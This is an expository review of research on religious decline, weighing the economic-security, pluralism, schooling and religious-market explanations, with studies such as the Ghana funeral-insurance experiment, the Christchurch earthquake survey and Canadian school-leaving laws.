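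One reason for caution is that religion has been declining steadily, so almost anything that grows steadily will correlate with its decline. Storm (2017), in *Does Economic Insecurity Predict Religiosity?*, examined 31 European countries between 2002 and 2014. National income and religiosity seemed to move in opposite directions, but the relationship was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the passage of time. Many European economies shrank during the 2008 financial crisis, but Storm found no clear sign that recession makes a country more religious.

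### Welfare as a substitute for religion

Churches once provided much of Europe's schooling, medical care and relief for the poor. Anthony Gill and Erik Lundsgaarde argued that these services gave people a major reason to belong to a church, and that this reason disappeared as the state took them over. Their argument differs a little from Norris and Inglehart's because it concerns practical help more than fear. People might stop attending once a church was no longer their best source of support, but still believe as much as before.

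Countries that spend more on welfare do tend to be less religious. Whether an increase in spending reduces religiosity is much less certain, as three studies show:

| Study | Countries | Effect of rising welfare spending on religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 31 in Europe | Attendance fell, even after allowing for time |
| Van Ingen and Moor | 51, mostly Western | No significant effect on attendance |
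| Te Grotenhuis and colleagues | 9 in Europe | Attendance rose in some countries and fell in others, averaging zero |

Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues also showed that a simple comparison can mislead. The strong correlation between welfare and religiosity in their data vanished when they separated differences between countries from changes within them. Molteni suggests that the three studies disagree because they cover different countries. That is plausible, but it would mean that welfare replaces religion only under conditions that nobody has yet specified.

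There is also evidence that religion affects the size of the welfare state. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that some people already rely on religion as insurance, so they see less need for the state to provide it. Religious countries would then choose smaller welfare states, which would produce the same pattern across countries as if large welfare states had weakened religion.

The best evidence that people use religion as practical insurance comes from Indonesia's financial crisis of the late 1990s. According to Storm, the economist Daniel Chen found that people hurt by the crisis took part more in Qur'an study groups and Islamic schools, but not in other social groups. Members of the religious groups lent to and helped one another, and they recovered faster. Participation helped less where people could borrow elsewhere.

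### An experiment with funeral insurance

*God Insures Those Who Pay?* (Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues, 2020) assigned insurance at random, whereas the researchers in Indonesia could only observe whom the crisis hurt. The study recruited 1,070 members of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, from 16 churches in Accra, Ghana, in 2015 and 2019. Funerals in Ghana are large and expensive. Some participants received a free one-year policy that would pay 1,000 cedis (about $265 in 2015) if they or a chosen relative died. A second group heard the same description of the policy but did not receive it, and a third heard nothing about insurance.

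Each participant then divided a sum worth a little less than an average day's income between themselves and their church, in private and away from the church building. In separate rounds, they made the same kind of choice for a charity for street children and for a national day of prayer. The researchers paid out one round chosen at random, so participants had a reason to take every choice seriously.

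A simple model shows why a fall in giving would be informative. A church member has income Y, gives away g, and faces a probability π of losing an amount D. If giving offers no protection, the member chooses g to get the highest value of

(1 − π) u(Y − g) + π u(Y − g − D) + θ f(g)

where u is the value of ordinary spending, f is the value of giving for its own sake, and θ is the weight the member puts on giving. Insurance makes D smaller. The member then has less need to keep money back for a bad year, so giving should rise. But if members believe that God protects people who give, they expect π to fall as g rises. Insurance then makes that protection less valuable, and if this effect is large enough, giving should fall.

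Among the 849 people who took part in ordinary weeks, members with insurance gave their church about 6 percentage points less of the money than members who had only heard about the policy. The average participant gave away about half, so the difference was more than a tenth of a typical gift. Gifts to the street children and the day of prayer fell by similar amounts, although neither would help pay for a funeral. Auriol and colleagues infer that participants gave partly to win God's protection, not just to earn help from their congregation. Their survey suggests that both kinds of insurance exist, since 23% of participants had at some point received financial help from the church.

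The experiment is good evidence for one link in the argument, that people will spend less on divine protection when they have another kind, but two results complicate it. First, insured members did not give significantly less than the third group, which had heard nothing about insurance. In 2015, hearing about the policy but not getting it led members to give more, perhaps because it made them think about death, and this accounted for much of the difference between them and insured members. In 2019, hearing about the policy had no such effect, and insurance still lowered gifts to the church, though by less. Second, insurance led to larger gifts among 221 participants whose churches were holding revival weeks, with daily services and appeals for money. Auriol and colleagues suggest that people who are already giving heavily feel protected, so insurance leaves them with more to give.

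The experiment also measured only how generous people were with a small sum on a single afternoon. Nobody knows whether years of reliable insurance would make the same people attend services less or believe less, as the security theory predicts.

### Insecure people within a country

In most studies, people with the most precarious lives are only slightly more religious than their neighbours. If insecurity makes people religious, the difference should be larger. Höllinger and Muckenhuber tested five kinds of personal insecurity using data on 49 countries and found that only two, material deprivation and the loss of a partner, were associated with significantly higher religiosity. Both effects were tiny, and the country a person lived in mattered far more.

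Losing a partner has the most consistent effect. Molteni found that it raised the probability of attending services at least monthly by about four percentage points. Illness has no consistent effect, perhaps because sick people want religion more but find it harder to get to a service. Norris and Inglehart reported larger gaps between rich and poor, but they simply compared income groups, which differ in education and age as well as in security.

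The most direct test of whether insecurity changes how religious people are is to follow the same people as their circumstances change. In 2024, Molteni could find only two studies that did this. One, by Storm, used a British survey that returned to the same households for almost two decades. When a household's income rose, its members attended services slightly less, but when income fell, they did not attend more. The other, by Molteni, used similar British and German surveys and found that only the death of a partner made people more religious, and only slightly.

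This does not contradict the large psychological literature showing that religion helps people cope with stress. A religious widow may get great comfort from her church without becoming more religious, and a widow who has never been religious may not think of going. During the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy, people with a case in the family reported more prayer and attendance, but only if they were raised religious. Molteni concludes that religion is mostly a resource for people who already know how to use it.

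### Earthquakes, wars and a pandemic

Disasters offer another kind of test because they strike whole communities, religious or not. On 22 February 2011 an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people. *Faith after an Earthquake* (Sibley and Bulbulia, 2012) compares the surrounding region of Canterbury with the rest of the country, using a national survey that questioned the same people before the earthquake, in 2009, and after it, in 2011. Of 501 respondents in Canterbury, 43 had taken up a religion since 2009 and 26 had given one up, so the religious share rose by 3.4 percentage points. In the rest of New Zealand the share fell by about 1.6 points.

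The difference between the regions is statistically significant, though the net gain in Canterbury was only 17 people. Unlike the Italian results, this one includes people who had said two years earlier that they had no religion. Some of them may have been returning to their childhood faith, but the survey comparison did not examine this. The study included only one survey round after the earthquake, so it cannot show whether the converts stayed religious.

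In *Acts of God?* (2019), the economist Jeanet Bentzen found that earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions around the world made people more religious, especially in districts that rarely suffered them. Predictable disasters in places used to them did not have this effect. This fits an old observation by the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski that people turn to magic where the outcome depends on chance and abandon it where they have reliable methods. According to Stolz, most of the effect Bentzen found wore off after some years, but some of it passed to the next generation.

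The pandemic caused a faster and more widespread reaction. *In crisis, we pray* (Bentzen, 2021) found that the share of Google searches that were for prayer rose by 30% across 107 countries in the early months of 2020, to the highest level on record. But a search is a weak sign of conviction. *In COVID We Trust*, a study of Italian regions, points out that people had more free time than usual and could not attend services, so some of the searches may have come from regular churchgoers looking for a replacement.

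Surveys in secular countries found smaller changes. For *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Religiosity*, Kanol and Michalowski surveyed 7,500 people in Germany over 13 waves. They found that religiosity rose among people whom the virus threatened personally, but not in response to the threat to society as a whole. Another German study found that trust in a higher power, prayer and meditation had all declined by the second lockdown. One research team in the Netherlands found that religiosity was the most stable of the attitudes it tracked.

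Earlier crises also had little lasting effect on religiosity. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had modest and short-lived effects on the religiosity of young Americans. Steve Bruce and David Voas found no increase in British religiosity from either world war or the Great Depression, although these threatened far more people for much longer than an earthquake does.

Sudden danger can therefore make some people more religious for months or, in Bentzen's disaster data, for some years. No case here shows danger reversing a country's secularization. This is a problem for the theory that rising security causes secularization, because it seems to predict that a country will become more religious again when it becomes less safe.

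### Security in childhood

Security is strongly correlated with lower religiosity between countries, but only weakly between individuals. Security may have little effect on religion, and the correlation between countries may come from schooling or something else that accompanies development. Or security may affect how a society brings up its children but have little effect on adults, an explanation Stolz and Molteni both favour as a way to rescue part of the theory.

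A hypothetical example shows how this could produce the observed pattern. In a dangerous country, parents of every income think children need religion, and 80% of children grow up religious. In a safe country, parents see less need for it, and 30% of children grow up religious. Nobody becomes more or less religious as an adult. Researchers would find a 50-point gap between the countries, but no gap between rich and poor within either country and no change in adults who became unemployed or ill. If they measured only people's current insecurity, they would wrongly conclude that security was irrelevant.

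Stolz compares religion to a language, which is useful only if other people speak it. A poor person in a secular country has few people to share a religion with, however insecure they feel, while a rich person in a religious country hears about religion everywhere. The comparison may also explain why danger doesn't easily reverse secularization. Once most people have stopped learning a religion, they won't learn it just because there is a crisis.

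Molteni adds that security may matter only up to a threshold. In a dangerous and religious society, faith is the usual way of coping, so parents have good reason to pass it on. As life gets safer and secular alternatives appear, many parents eventually stop thinking a religious upbringing is worth the effort. Religion then keeps declining through cohort replacement, even if life stops getting safer. This would explain why development accounts for the difference in religiosity between Rwanda and Sweden but not between France and Belgium, which both passed the threshold long ago. It would also explain why studies of European countries over short periods find so little effect of security.

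Some evidence supports this version. A study of 26 European countries by Tim Immerzeel and Frank van Tubergen found that adults whose parents had been unemployed were more religious. The effect of disasters on the next generation also supports it, as does the steep fall in religious affiliation among Britons born soon after the Second World War, who grew up with antibiotics and a new welfare state.

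British history also contains evidence against the security explanation. Children who grew up during the Depression and the bombing of British cities should have been at least as religious as those born a little earlier. But according to Stolz, every generation since about 1900 has been a little less religious than the one before. A defender could reply that child mortality kept falling through those decades, so parents felt safer in the way that mattered most. That may be right, but it means that what the explanation predicts depends heavily on which danger a researcher counts.

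Muslim-majority countries are a larger exception. Many are moderately developed, which should have been enough to start the decline, but Molteni compared people born around 1930 and around 1990 and found little sign of it. Stolz and colleagues found age gaps in these countries, which suggest that the decline may have begun. Either way, nobody identified in advance the level of development at which it would start.

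The upbringing version explains the weak results for individuals, but few researchers have tested it directly. They would need to link adults' religiosity to conditions where and when they grew up, and to compare places that became safer at different times while their schools changed little. On current evidence, great insecurity probably helps keep a society religious, but there is no good estimate of how much of any country's religious decline came from people becoming more secure.

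### Creeds that offer no reassurance

The theory's second premise is that religion reassures people in danger, so the theory applies only to belief systems that people use for comfort. The doctrine of equal human rights, for instance, includes no afterlife and no promise that suffering has a purpose. If a belief system like this erodes as life gets safer, something other than rising security must explain it.

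Security might strengthen some creeds. In Inglehart's revised account, norms of individual choice spread because people no longer fear for their survival. A moral code built on those norms should be most at risk when life becomes more dangerous, whereas the theory predicts the opposite for religion. The studies of disasters and recessions did not test this prediction about secular creeds because they measured only religion. If people mostly keep the values they grew up with, a short crisis would probably do little lasting damage to a secular creed.

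But many secular creeds do offer reassurance. Nationalism promises the protection of a strong community, and communism promised an end to poverty. Sibley and Bulbulia cite experiments by Aaron Kay and colleagues in which lowering people's confidence in either God or the government raised their confidence in the other, as though the two were partly interchangeable. A political creed that appeals to people because it promises protection could therefore lose support once they feel safe without it, much as a church might.

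A creed can also have uses other than comfort. In Inglehart's revision, religious norms lost support because societies no longer needed high birth rates, and a secular code with the same rules would have faced the same pressure. The broader theory is that a creed becomes vulnerable when conditions no longer reward the behavior it requires. This covers far more cases than the original theory but is harder to refute, because after any creed has declined, someone can usually think of a purpose it no longer served.

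Molteni explains the Muslim exception by arguing that Islam has become so much a part of people's social and cultural identity that it no longer depends on helping them cope with danger. If so, even a religion that offers a great deal of reassurance can keep followers who have little need for reassurance. To predict whether security will erode a creed, researchers would first need to know what its adherents get from it, but the surveys behind the security theory mostly asked how religious and how safe people were.

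## Exposure to rival views as an explanation

A second explanation for religious decline is that people find a belief obvious when everyone around them shares it, and become less certain of it when they live among people who believe something else. This explanation does not depend on what people get from their beliefs, so it applies to secular creeds as well as religions.

### Berger's argument

The best-known version comes from *The Sacred Canopy* (Berger, 1967), which starts from the claim that every belief system needs a plausibility structure, Berger's term for the social surroundings that make a belief seem obviously true. Children learn a religion from parents, teachers and neighbours who all take it for granted, and daily life keeps confirming it. Berger's example was the religion of the Incas, which seemed real to them as long as their society was intact. It fell apart quickly once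 the Spanish destroyed that society, although nobody had refuted it.

A religion with a monopoly can protect itself by killing dissenters or keeping them apart from believers, and medieval Christendom did both. These methods mostly fail in modern societies, so believers have to live beside what Berger called "all those others", people who don't share the religion and get on with their lives without confirming it.

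Contact with rival views changes how people hold a belief, even if they keep it. The belief stops being something every sane person knows and becomes an opinion on which intelligent people differ. Berger thought the American phrase "religious preference" captured this change. A believer now has to choose the religion, knowing that other choices are possible.

Finally, Berger argued that a chosen belief is easier to lose, because it takes effort to maintain and doubts remain in the background. Churches also have to attract people who are free to go elsewhere, so they adjust their teaching to suit them, and teaching that changes with popular taste is hard to present as eternal truth. He concluded that pluralism produces a crisis of credibility for religion, and thought dogmatic Marxism faced much the same problem.

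In Berger's sense, a creed can lose "plausibility" without anyone producing a new argument against it, because the people who used to confirm it have moved away, died or changed their minds. Ammerman (2018) notes in *From Canopies to Conversations* that new readers often take him to mean that modern people find religion illogical.

The last step is the weakest. People choose their spouses and careers, know they could have chosen differently, and often stay committed for life. Berger also wrote that secularization produces pluralism just as pluralism produces secularization. If so, finding that diverse places are less religious would not show whether pluralism or secularization came first.

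### Belief as one option among several

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave a related account in *A Secular Age* (2007). He asked why it was almost impossible not to believe in God in the Western world of 1500, while many people now find unbelief easy. He answered that belief in God has become one option among several, and often not the easiest.

Taylor argued that this required both doubt and another way for people to make sense of their lives. He called that alternative exclusive humanism, a moral outlook that aims at human flourishing and nothing beyond it. In his account, Europeans had to develop this outlook over centuries, partly from Christian ideas; it was not simply what remained once science had cleared religion away. A dominant creed might therefore survive much private doubt if doubters had no attractive alternative.

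Taylor was also more specific about which dissenters matter. A foreigner with strange customs poses little threat to a person's faith, because it is hard to imagine becoming like that foreigner. It is much harder to avoid asking why one's own way is right when a colleague has the same job, tastes and politics and differs only in religion. Taylor called this effect "fragilization" and thought it also happened to atheists with thoughtful religious friends. He did not think it had to weaken faith, since a faith that has honestly faced the alternatives may be stronger for it.

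On its own, fragilization predicts more switching in every direction. It predicts religious decline only if people leave religion at a higher rate than they join it. Pew's finding that people who leave religion outnumber those who join it does not establish that the rate of leaving is higher, because far more people grow up with a religion than without one.

### Berger changes his mind

In the 1990s Berger gave up his conclusion but kept most of the argument. Pollack, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Sociology of Religion*, quotes him as writing in 2001 that he had been "wrong about secularization, but right about pluralism". He still thought pluralism destroys the sense that a belief is self-evident. But he now held that people can live by beliefs they no longer take for granted, so pluralism affects how they believe more than what they believe.

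In First Things' *Secularization Falsified*, Berger argued that modernity always brings a plurality of worldviews but does not always make people less religious. As evidence, he pointed to revivals within Islam and to the spread of Pentecostalism, a form of Protestantism that emphasizes miraculous healing and speaking in tongues. He saw only two exceptions to a "furiously religious world": western and central Europe, and an international class of highly educated people. First Things' *Secularization Theory and Social Peace* quotes him as later admitting that he had overlooked the possibility that one person could be both religious and secular, depending on the situation.

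The evidence is less damaging to his original theory than he thought. By his own account, the Islamic revival took place mostly among people who were already Muslims, so it is weak evidence about what happens when believers meet rival views. Pentecostalism is a better counterexample, because it spread through mass conversion, often in places where it was new. His other main case was the United States, which was both diverse and religious. That case has weakened since he wrote, because the share of Americans with no religious affiliation grew quickly in the 2010s.

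### Can a small group replace a whole society?

The sociologist Christian Smith offered a different reply in *American Evangelicalism* (1998). He argued that believers need only a "sacred umbrella", a small group of people who share their faith, rather than a sacred canopy over a whole society. He also argued that disagreement with outsiders can help, by giving members something to define themselves against. His main evidence was that American evangelicals were more committed than other large Christian groups on many measures, even though most lived and worked among people who did not share their views.

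Ammerman agrees that small groups are enough to sustain belief and adds that they don't need to be closed off from outsiders. In her research, people described their everyday lives in religious terms most often if they took part in activities beyond weekly worship, such as choirs, committees and study groups, where members could talk informally. This fits the idea that conversation sustains belief, but devout people are also more likely to join such activities, so the pattern doesn't show that the conversations made them devout.

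Steve Bruce, a British defender of secularization theory, explains the same evangelicals in nearly the opposite way. According to Mastiaux's *Secularization*, Bruce holds that loose regulation of American education and media let conservative Christians build their own schools, universities and broadcasters, which shielded members from other views. On this account, evangelicals are evidence for Berger's original theory. Berger had said that a religion without a monopoly could survive by building a society within a society, and that Jews confined to a ghetto were much less likely to leave Judaism than Jews in an open society.

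If Smith is right, evangelicals with many non-evangelical friends should be about as committed as other evangelicals, or more so. If Bruce is right, they should be the first to drift away.

Even if Smith is right, his argument doesn't show how a value system can stay dominant. It explains how a creed can thrive as one among many by drawing strength from being surrounded by people who reject it, and a creed in that position has already lost its dominance.

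### A model of competition for members

Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2018), in *A mathematical model of social group competition*, turned a simple version of social influence into an equation. They divided a society into people with a religion and people without one, and assumed that each group attracts members in two ways, by being large and by seeming beneficial. The benefits can be social, economic or spiritual. The equation is

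dx/dt = c(1 − x)x^a u − cx(1 − x)^a (1 − u)

where

- x is the share of people without a religion, so 1 − x is the share with one
- t is time, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing
- u is the perceived benefit of having no religion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 − u is the perceived benefit of having one
- a sets how strongly the size of a group affects its attraction
- c sets how quickly people switch.

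The first term is the flow of people out of religion and the second is the flow into it.

If a equals 1, the equation reduces to dx/dt = cx(1 − x)(2u − 1), so the direction of change depends only on u. When u is above one half, the unaffiliated grow from any starting share, however small, until religion disappears. If a is less than 1, small groups attract disproportionately many people, and the two groups can coexist indefinitely.

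If a is greater than 1, a majority has an extra advantage. Suppose that 5% of people have no religion. The religious group is 19 times as large, and when a is 2 its size makes it 19 squared, or 361, times as attractive. The unaffiliated can grow only if the benefit of having no religion is great enough to overcome this. Setting the two flows equal gives the threshold that u has to exceed:

u = 1 / (1 + (x / (1 − x))^(a − 1))

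| Exponent a | Threshold for u when 5% have no religion | Threshold for u when 30% have no religion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

With an exponent of 2, a religion that 95% of people follow is stable until its perceived benefit, 1 − u, falls below 0.05. It could seem less and less useful to its members for a long time without visibly shrinking. Once decline began, it would reinforce itself, because the value of u needed to sustain it drops as the minority grows. It would also be hard to reverse. If u rose to 0.96, stayed there until 30% of people had left, and then fell back to 0.75, the religion would keep shrinking, even though 0.75 would have been far too low to start the decline.

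Abrams and colleagues fitted their equation to 85 sets of census figures from nine countries, including Ireland, Finland and New Zealand. Each set covered a whole country or a single region. They let u and the starting share differ from place to place but used the same a and c everywhere. They set a at 1 because the fit was best near that value, though nearby values did almost as well. Their estimate of u was 0.56 for the Netherlands and 0.70 for the Swiss canton of Schwyz. With c at about 0.2 a year, the Dutch figure implies that the ratio of unaffiliated to affiliated people doubles roughly every 29 years, and that nearly 70% of the Dutch will be unaffiliated by the middle of the century.

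The fit shows that an S-shaped curve describes the growth of non-affiliation well in these places, but not that group size or perceived benefit caused the growth. Fixed rates of loss between generations also produce an S-shaped curve, even if nobody pays attention to group size. Abrams and colleagues did not measure the benefit of religion separately. They inferred u from the census figures, so a value above one half only reflects the fact that the unaffiliated were growing. Their equation also lets people switch at any age, whereas cohort replacement accounts for much of the decline in countries where researchers have separated it from individual switching.

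The fit is no evidence for a threshold either, since the model has no threshold when a equals 1. But it is only weak evidence against one, because all nine countries were already secularizing. A threshold would be easiest to detect in places where religion kept its majority even as the case for leaving grew.

The study also simulated 500 people in two groups that mostly keep to themselves, with links within each group up to 100 times as common as links between them. Isolation delayed the outcome, but the same group still won. Each tenfold cut in contact between the groups added roughly the same delay. This result may not carry over to Smith's sacred umbrellas, because the simulation assumed that everyone sees the same benefit in belonging. Smith claims that a close group makes membership more valuable to its own members, which would give them a different u from their neighbours.

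### Friends and the internet

Berger's argument requires people to have personal contact with those of other religions, and there is some evidence that they do. Stolz describes a study by Daniel Olson and Paul Perl, who found that people are more likely to have a close friend from another religion where a larger share of the local population belongs to other religions. People in mixed areas could instead have made close friends only within their own religion. But Olson and Perl did not test whether such friendships weaken belief. Comparisons of whole counties and cities address that question more directly, although they have statistical problems.

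The internet can expose people to rival views even when their neighbours all agree with them. *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use* (Downey, 2014) analysed surveys of 8,951 Americans between 2000 and 2010. After allowing for religious upbringing, education, income and year of birth, Downey found that people who used the web more were less likely to have a religion. Among people raised in a religion, the odds of having one were 18% lower for those who spent at least two hours a week online, and 42% lower for those who spent more than seven. In a typical case, heavy use was associated with a drop in the probability of having a religion from 88% to 81%.

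Downey then used his model to estimate that 5.1 million more Americans would have had a religion if nobody had used the internet. That is about 20% of the growth in the unaffiliated since the 1980s. The margin of error was wide, from 1.8 million to 7.2 million.

That estimate assumes that internet use caused people to leave, which the surveys cannot show. People who already had doubts may have gone online to read about them. Downey argues that a hidden third factor is unlikely because it would have had to spread at the same time as the internet. But a trait that had not spread could produce the same pattern. If people who enjoy novelty were quick both to go online and to leave their churches, heavy users would be less religious even if the internet had no effect. Something else could then have caused the national decline.

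Much of the rise also came too early for the internet to explain easily. The unaffiliated share rose from an average of 7.1% in the 1980s to 10.2% in the next decade and 15.3% in the one after that, so more than a third of the increase had appeared by the 1990s, when few Americans were online for most of the decade. The internet may have made a real difference, but the 20% estimate is closer to a guess than a measurement. Downey's data also end in 2010, long before people could discuss their doubts with a chatbot.

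### What an extra year of school does

Evidence on schooling is stronger because governments changed schooling requirements for reasons unrelated to any pupil's faith. Simple comparisons between more and less educated people are misleading. In many surveys, educated people attend church more often, perhaps because sociable people tend both to stay in school and to join things. When a law makes everyone stay in school for another year, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the people it covers with those born slightly too early to be covered.

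*The Effect of Education on Religion* (Hungerman, 2013) applied this method to Canada, where most provinces raised their school-leaving age between 1938 and 1969. The study used census records of about 755,000 people. In Quebec, which raised the age from 14 to 15 in 1961, the first pupils under the new law got about 0.2 years more schooling on average than those just before them. As adults, they were about one percentage point more likely to have no religion. Dividing one point by 0.2 years gives an effect of about five points for each extra year of schooling.

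Quebec was changing quickly in the 1960s for other reasons, as the province took over schools and hospitals that the Catholic Church had run. But Hungerman's estimate without Quebec was 4.7 points, similar to the main estimates of 4.4 and 5.7 points for all provinces together. Leaving out one province at a time gave estimates as low as 2.5 points. Hungerman also found no sign that religion had begun to decline before the laws changed.

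If these figures applied to everyone, the two extra years of schooling that Canadians gained between 1971 and 2001 would explain almost nine points of the 11.7-point rise in non-affiliation. That is a large assumption, because the laws affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school at 14 or 15, and nobody knows whether a year of university has the same effect on someone who chose to go.

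Mocan and Pogorelova (2014), in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, studied reforms in 11 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. They compared people born up to four years too early to be affected by each reform with people born up to four years after the first group it affected. An extra year of schooling lowered the shares who attended services weekly and who prayed daily by about 10 percentage points each. It had no clear effect on the share who attended several times a week, so the most devout seem to have been unaffected.

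The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size, which is suspiciously large. Only 19% of the sample attended weekly, so two extra years of schooling would eliminate weekly attendance. The reforms added about 0.4 years, which implies a more believable difference of four percentage points between the groups. Some of that difference could be ordinary generational decline, since the groups differed in age by about four years. Mocan and Pogorelova controlled for age, and the result held when they checked it by allowing for a separate trend across birth years in each country.

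Two other studies found similar effects. In *Education and religious decline*, Dilmaghani (2019) used different Canadian surveys and found that schooling reduced both affiliation and attendance, and that attendance fell more among Catholics. Hungerman's less precise figures suggest that Protestants were more likely to drop their affiliation. Both could be true if Catholics stop going to Mass but still call themselves Catholic. Mocan and Pogorelova report that raising compulsory schooling in Turkey from five years to eight made women less likely to call themselves religious, wear a headscarf or vote for an Islamic party. The Turkish result matters because most of the other evidence comes from historically Christian countries.

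### Ideas, security or family

These studies show that schooling can reduce religiosity, but they don't show how. Dawn (2014) reports that Hungerman considered three possible explanations: higher earnings, exposure to science and exposure to other cultures. Of these, only exposure to other cultures is Berger's argument.

Better reasoning or scientific knowledge might make supernatural claims harder to accept. Mocan and Pogorelova found that an extra year of school also reduced belief in lucky charms by 11 or 12 points, though with less statistical certainty than the results for religion. This would fit the idea that schooling makes people more critical, but it would also fit the security explanation, because people rely on magic less when their lives depend less on chance. The lessons were also not always secular, since Quebec's schools taught religion and several provinces funded Catholic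 schools through taxes.

Greater security is a less likely explanation for the effects of schooling. People who had to stay in school later earned more and were less often unemployed. But studies that follow adults over time find that a rise in income only slightly affects how often they attend services, far too little to account for the effects of schooling. Accounting for employment in the European analysis also made little difference. If security mainly affects how parents bring up children, the added security from longer schooling should change religiosity in the next generation, but these studies found the change in the pupils themselves.

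Third, school may weaken the family's influence. A 15-year-old who stays in school spends the day with classmates and teachers instead of working on the family farm or in a parent's shop, and may later take a job in a town where fewer people know the family. In Berger's terms, the pupil has moved to a different plausibility structure. None of these studies measured parents' influence or pupils' friendships, so this remains a guess. Mocan and Pogorelova found that controlling for marriage and number of children barely changed their results. This is some evidence that schooling does not reduce religiosity by delaying family life, but it does not rule out the influence of classmates.

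Comparing different kinds of school could help separate these explanations. If belief weakens because students meet people with other views, an extra year among classmates of the same faith should have little effect, even with good science lessons. If it weakens mainly because of the lessons, the effect should be about as large in a church school as in a mixed school that teaches the same science.

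## The religious-market explanation and the test of diversity

Rodney Stark, Roger Finke and Laurence Iannaccone agreed with Berger that diversity makes religions compete but, contrary to his prediction, they expected competition to fill churches. In their religious-market model, the amount of religious activity in a society depends mainly on how well its churches serve people, and churches with rivals serve people better. Berger's theory implies that a dominant value system is safest when people never meet an alternative, while the market model implies that keeping alternatives away weakens it.

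### Steady demand and lazy monopolies

The model assumes that demand for religion hardly changes, because people everywhere want things that only a religion offers, such as eternal life. If attendance differs between two countries, or falls over time, the suppliers are probably the cause. The security explanation assumes instead that demand falls as life gets safer.

People also want different kinds of religion. Some want strict rules and long services, while others want a church that asks little of them, and tastes vary with class, income and ethnic background. No single church can suit everyone, so a monopoly leaves many people without a church they like. Its clergy have little reason to try harder, especially if the state pays them regardless of attendance. When the market opens, new churches recruit the people the old one neglected, and the old one has to improve or lose members. Total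 participation should then rise. Governments can prevent this by banning rival churches or subsidizing a favoured one, and the model predicts that either policy will eventually depress religion.

The United States was the model's main example. *Religion and Economic Development* (Becker, Panin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research by economists, summarizes Finke and Stark's account of its early history. Between 1776 and 1850, the older Protestant churches lost ground rapidly to the Baptists and Methodists, then considered upstart sects. Finke and Stark attributed the newcomers' success to their organization, clergy, recruiting methods and democratic theology. They also argued that the open religious market explained the long-term rise in church membership.

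Religious-market theorists offered Europe as evidence that monopoly lowers religious participation. Scandinavia, with its state-supported Lutheran churches, had the lowest participation in Protestant Europe. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany had more religious diversity, less state control and higher participation. On this view, Scandinavians participated less mainly because their churches served them poorly, rather than because they had lost interest in religion.

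Chaves and Gorski (2001), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, describe weaknesses in both stories. The European comparison works only if it leaves out the Catholic countries. Ireland, Poland, Italy and Austria had little religious diversity, yet their people attended church more than people in Protestant countries did. The Catholic Church's part in national liberation might explain the high attendance in Ireland and Poland, but Italy and Austria have no such history. The timing is also wrong, because participation fell from the late nineteenth century even as European states generally loosened their ties to churches and new denominations spread.

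The American membership figures are hard to interpret because churches used to be stricter about whom they admitted. Many early Americans may have attended churches they did not belong to, whereas today more people belong than attend. One historian whom Chaves and Gorski cite thinks participation has stayed roughly level since the seventeenth century.

Market theorists responded to some of the European cases by arguing that conflict between religious groups can energize believers as competition does. On this account, Dutch religion declined as the country's old religious conflicts faded. That may be true, but older theories of secularization also held that religion stays strong where it is bound up with political conflict, so the Dutch case does not favour the market model over its rivals.

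### Why a church might gain by asking for more

Iannaccone added an explanation of why demanding churches often do well. Members of a congregation jointly produce much of what they value in it, including lively worship, friendship and help in hard times. Some people will enjoy these things while contributing little, which economists call free riding. A church can't easily measure each person's effort, but it can require everyone to make visible sacrifices that half-hearted members won't accept, such as wearing distinctive clothing or giving up alcohol.

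A hypothetical church shows how this could leave the remaining members better off. It has 60 committed members who each give it 10 hours a month and 40 free riders who each give 1, for an average of 6.4. Suppose each member's benefit equals the average number of hours, so everyone gets 6.4 units. The free riders stay because they would get only 5 units by spending Sunday elsewhere. The church then bans drinking and dancing. The ban reduces committed members' benefit by 2 units and free riders' by 6, because free riders have more of a social life outside the church. Even if the average rose to 10 hours, a free rider would now get only 4 units, so all 40 leave. The average among the remaining members is 10 hours, so each gets 8 units after subtracting the 2 lost to the ban, up from 6.4 before it.

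The church has also lost 40% of its members. Strictness can therefore keep a minority creed vigorous, but it works poorly for a creed that wants to include everyone. Iannaccone applied the same reasoning to communes, fraternities and political parties, so this limit does not depend on anything supernatural.

The argument also suggests who will join strict groups. In a formal version by McBride (2007), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, a stricter church offers greater religious benefits but leaves less time for work and makes useful outside contacts harder to form. People who could earn higher wages lose more from these restrictions, so they prefer less strict churches. Iannaccone's ranking of American denominations puts Episcopalians and Presbyterians at the lenient end, Southern Baptists in the upper middle, and Mormons and Seventh-day Adventists among the strictest.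 The theory fits the strictest groups best. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, notes that it has trouble explaining churches that ask for moderate sacrifice, which include many large denominations.

### The American cities of 1906

To test whether competition increases participation, researchers needed a measure of competition. Most used the diversity index, which is

diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

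where each s is one group's share of all the religious people in an area. The index is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group, and it approaches 1 if people are spread evenly over many groups. It equals the probability that two religious people picked at random belong to different groups.

In 1988 Finke and Stark applied the index to the 150 largest American cities, using denominations' own membership figures from 1906. Contrary to their theory, people in more diverse cities were less likely to belong to a church, with a correlation of −.40 between diversity and the membership rate. The relationship became positive only when they controlled for the percentage of Catholics in each city.

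The sociologist Kevin Breault objected the following year. He found a negative relationship across American counties in 1980, and pointed out that diversity and the percentage of Catholics had a correlation of −.88 in the 1906 data. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two explanatory variables that are so closely correlated. Finke and Stark replied that controlling for the percentage of Catholics was justified because the index missed the great variety within the Catholic Church.

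They also reported recalculating Breault's figures and finding a positive relationship, but they had made an error in computing the index that reversed its sign. Daniel Olson discovered the error ten years later, and until then it made Breault's work look unreliable. Chaves and Gorski think Breault's critique should have settled the matter in 1989.

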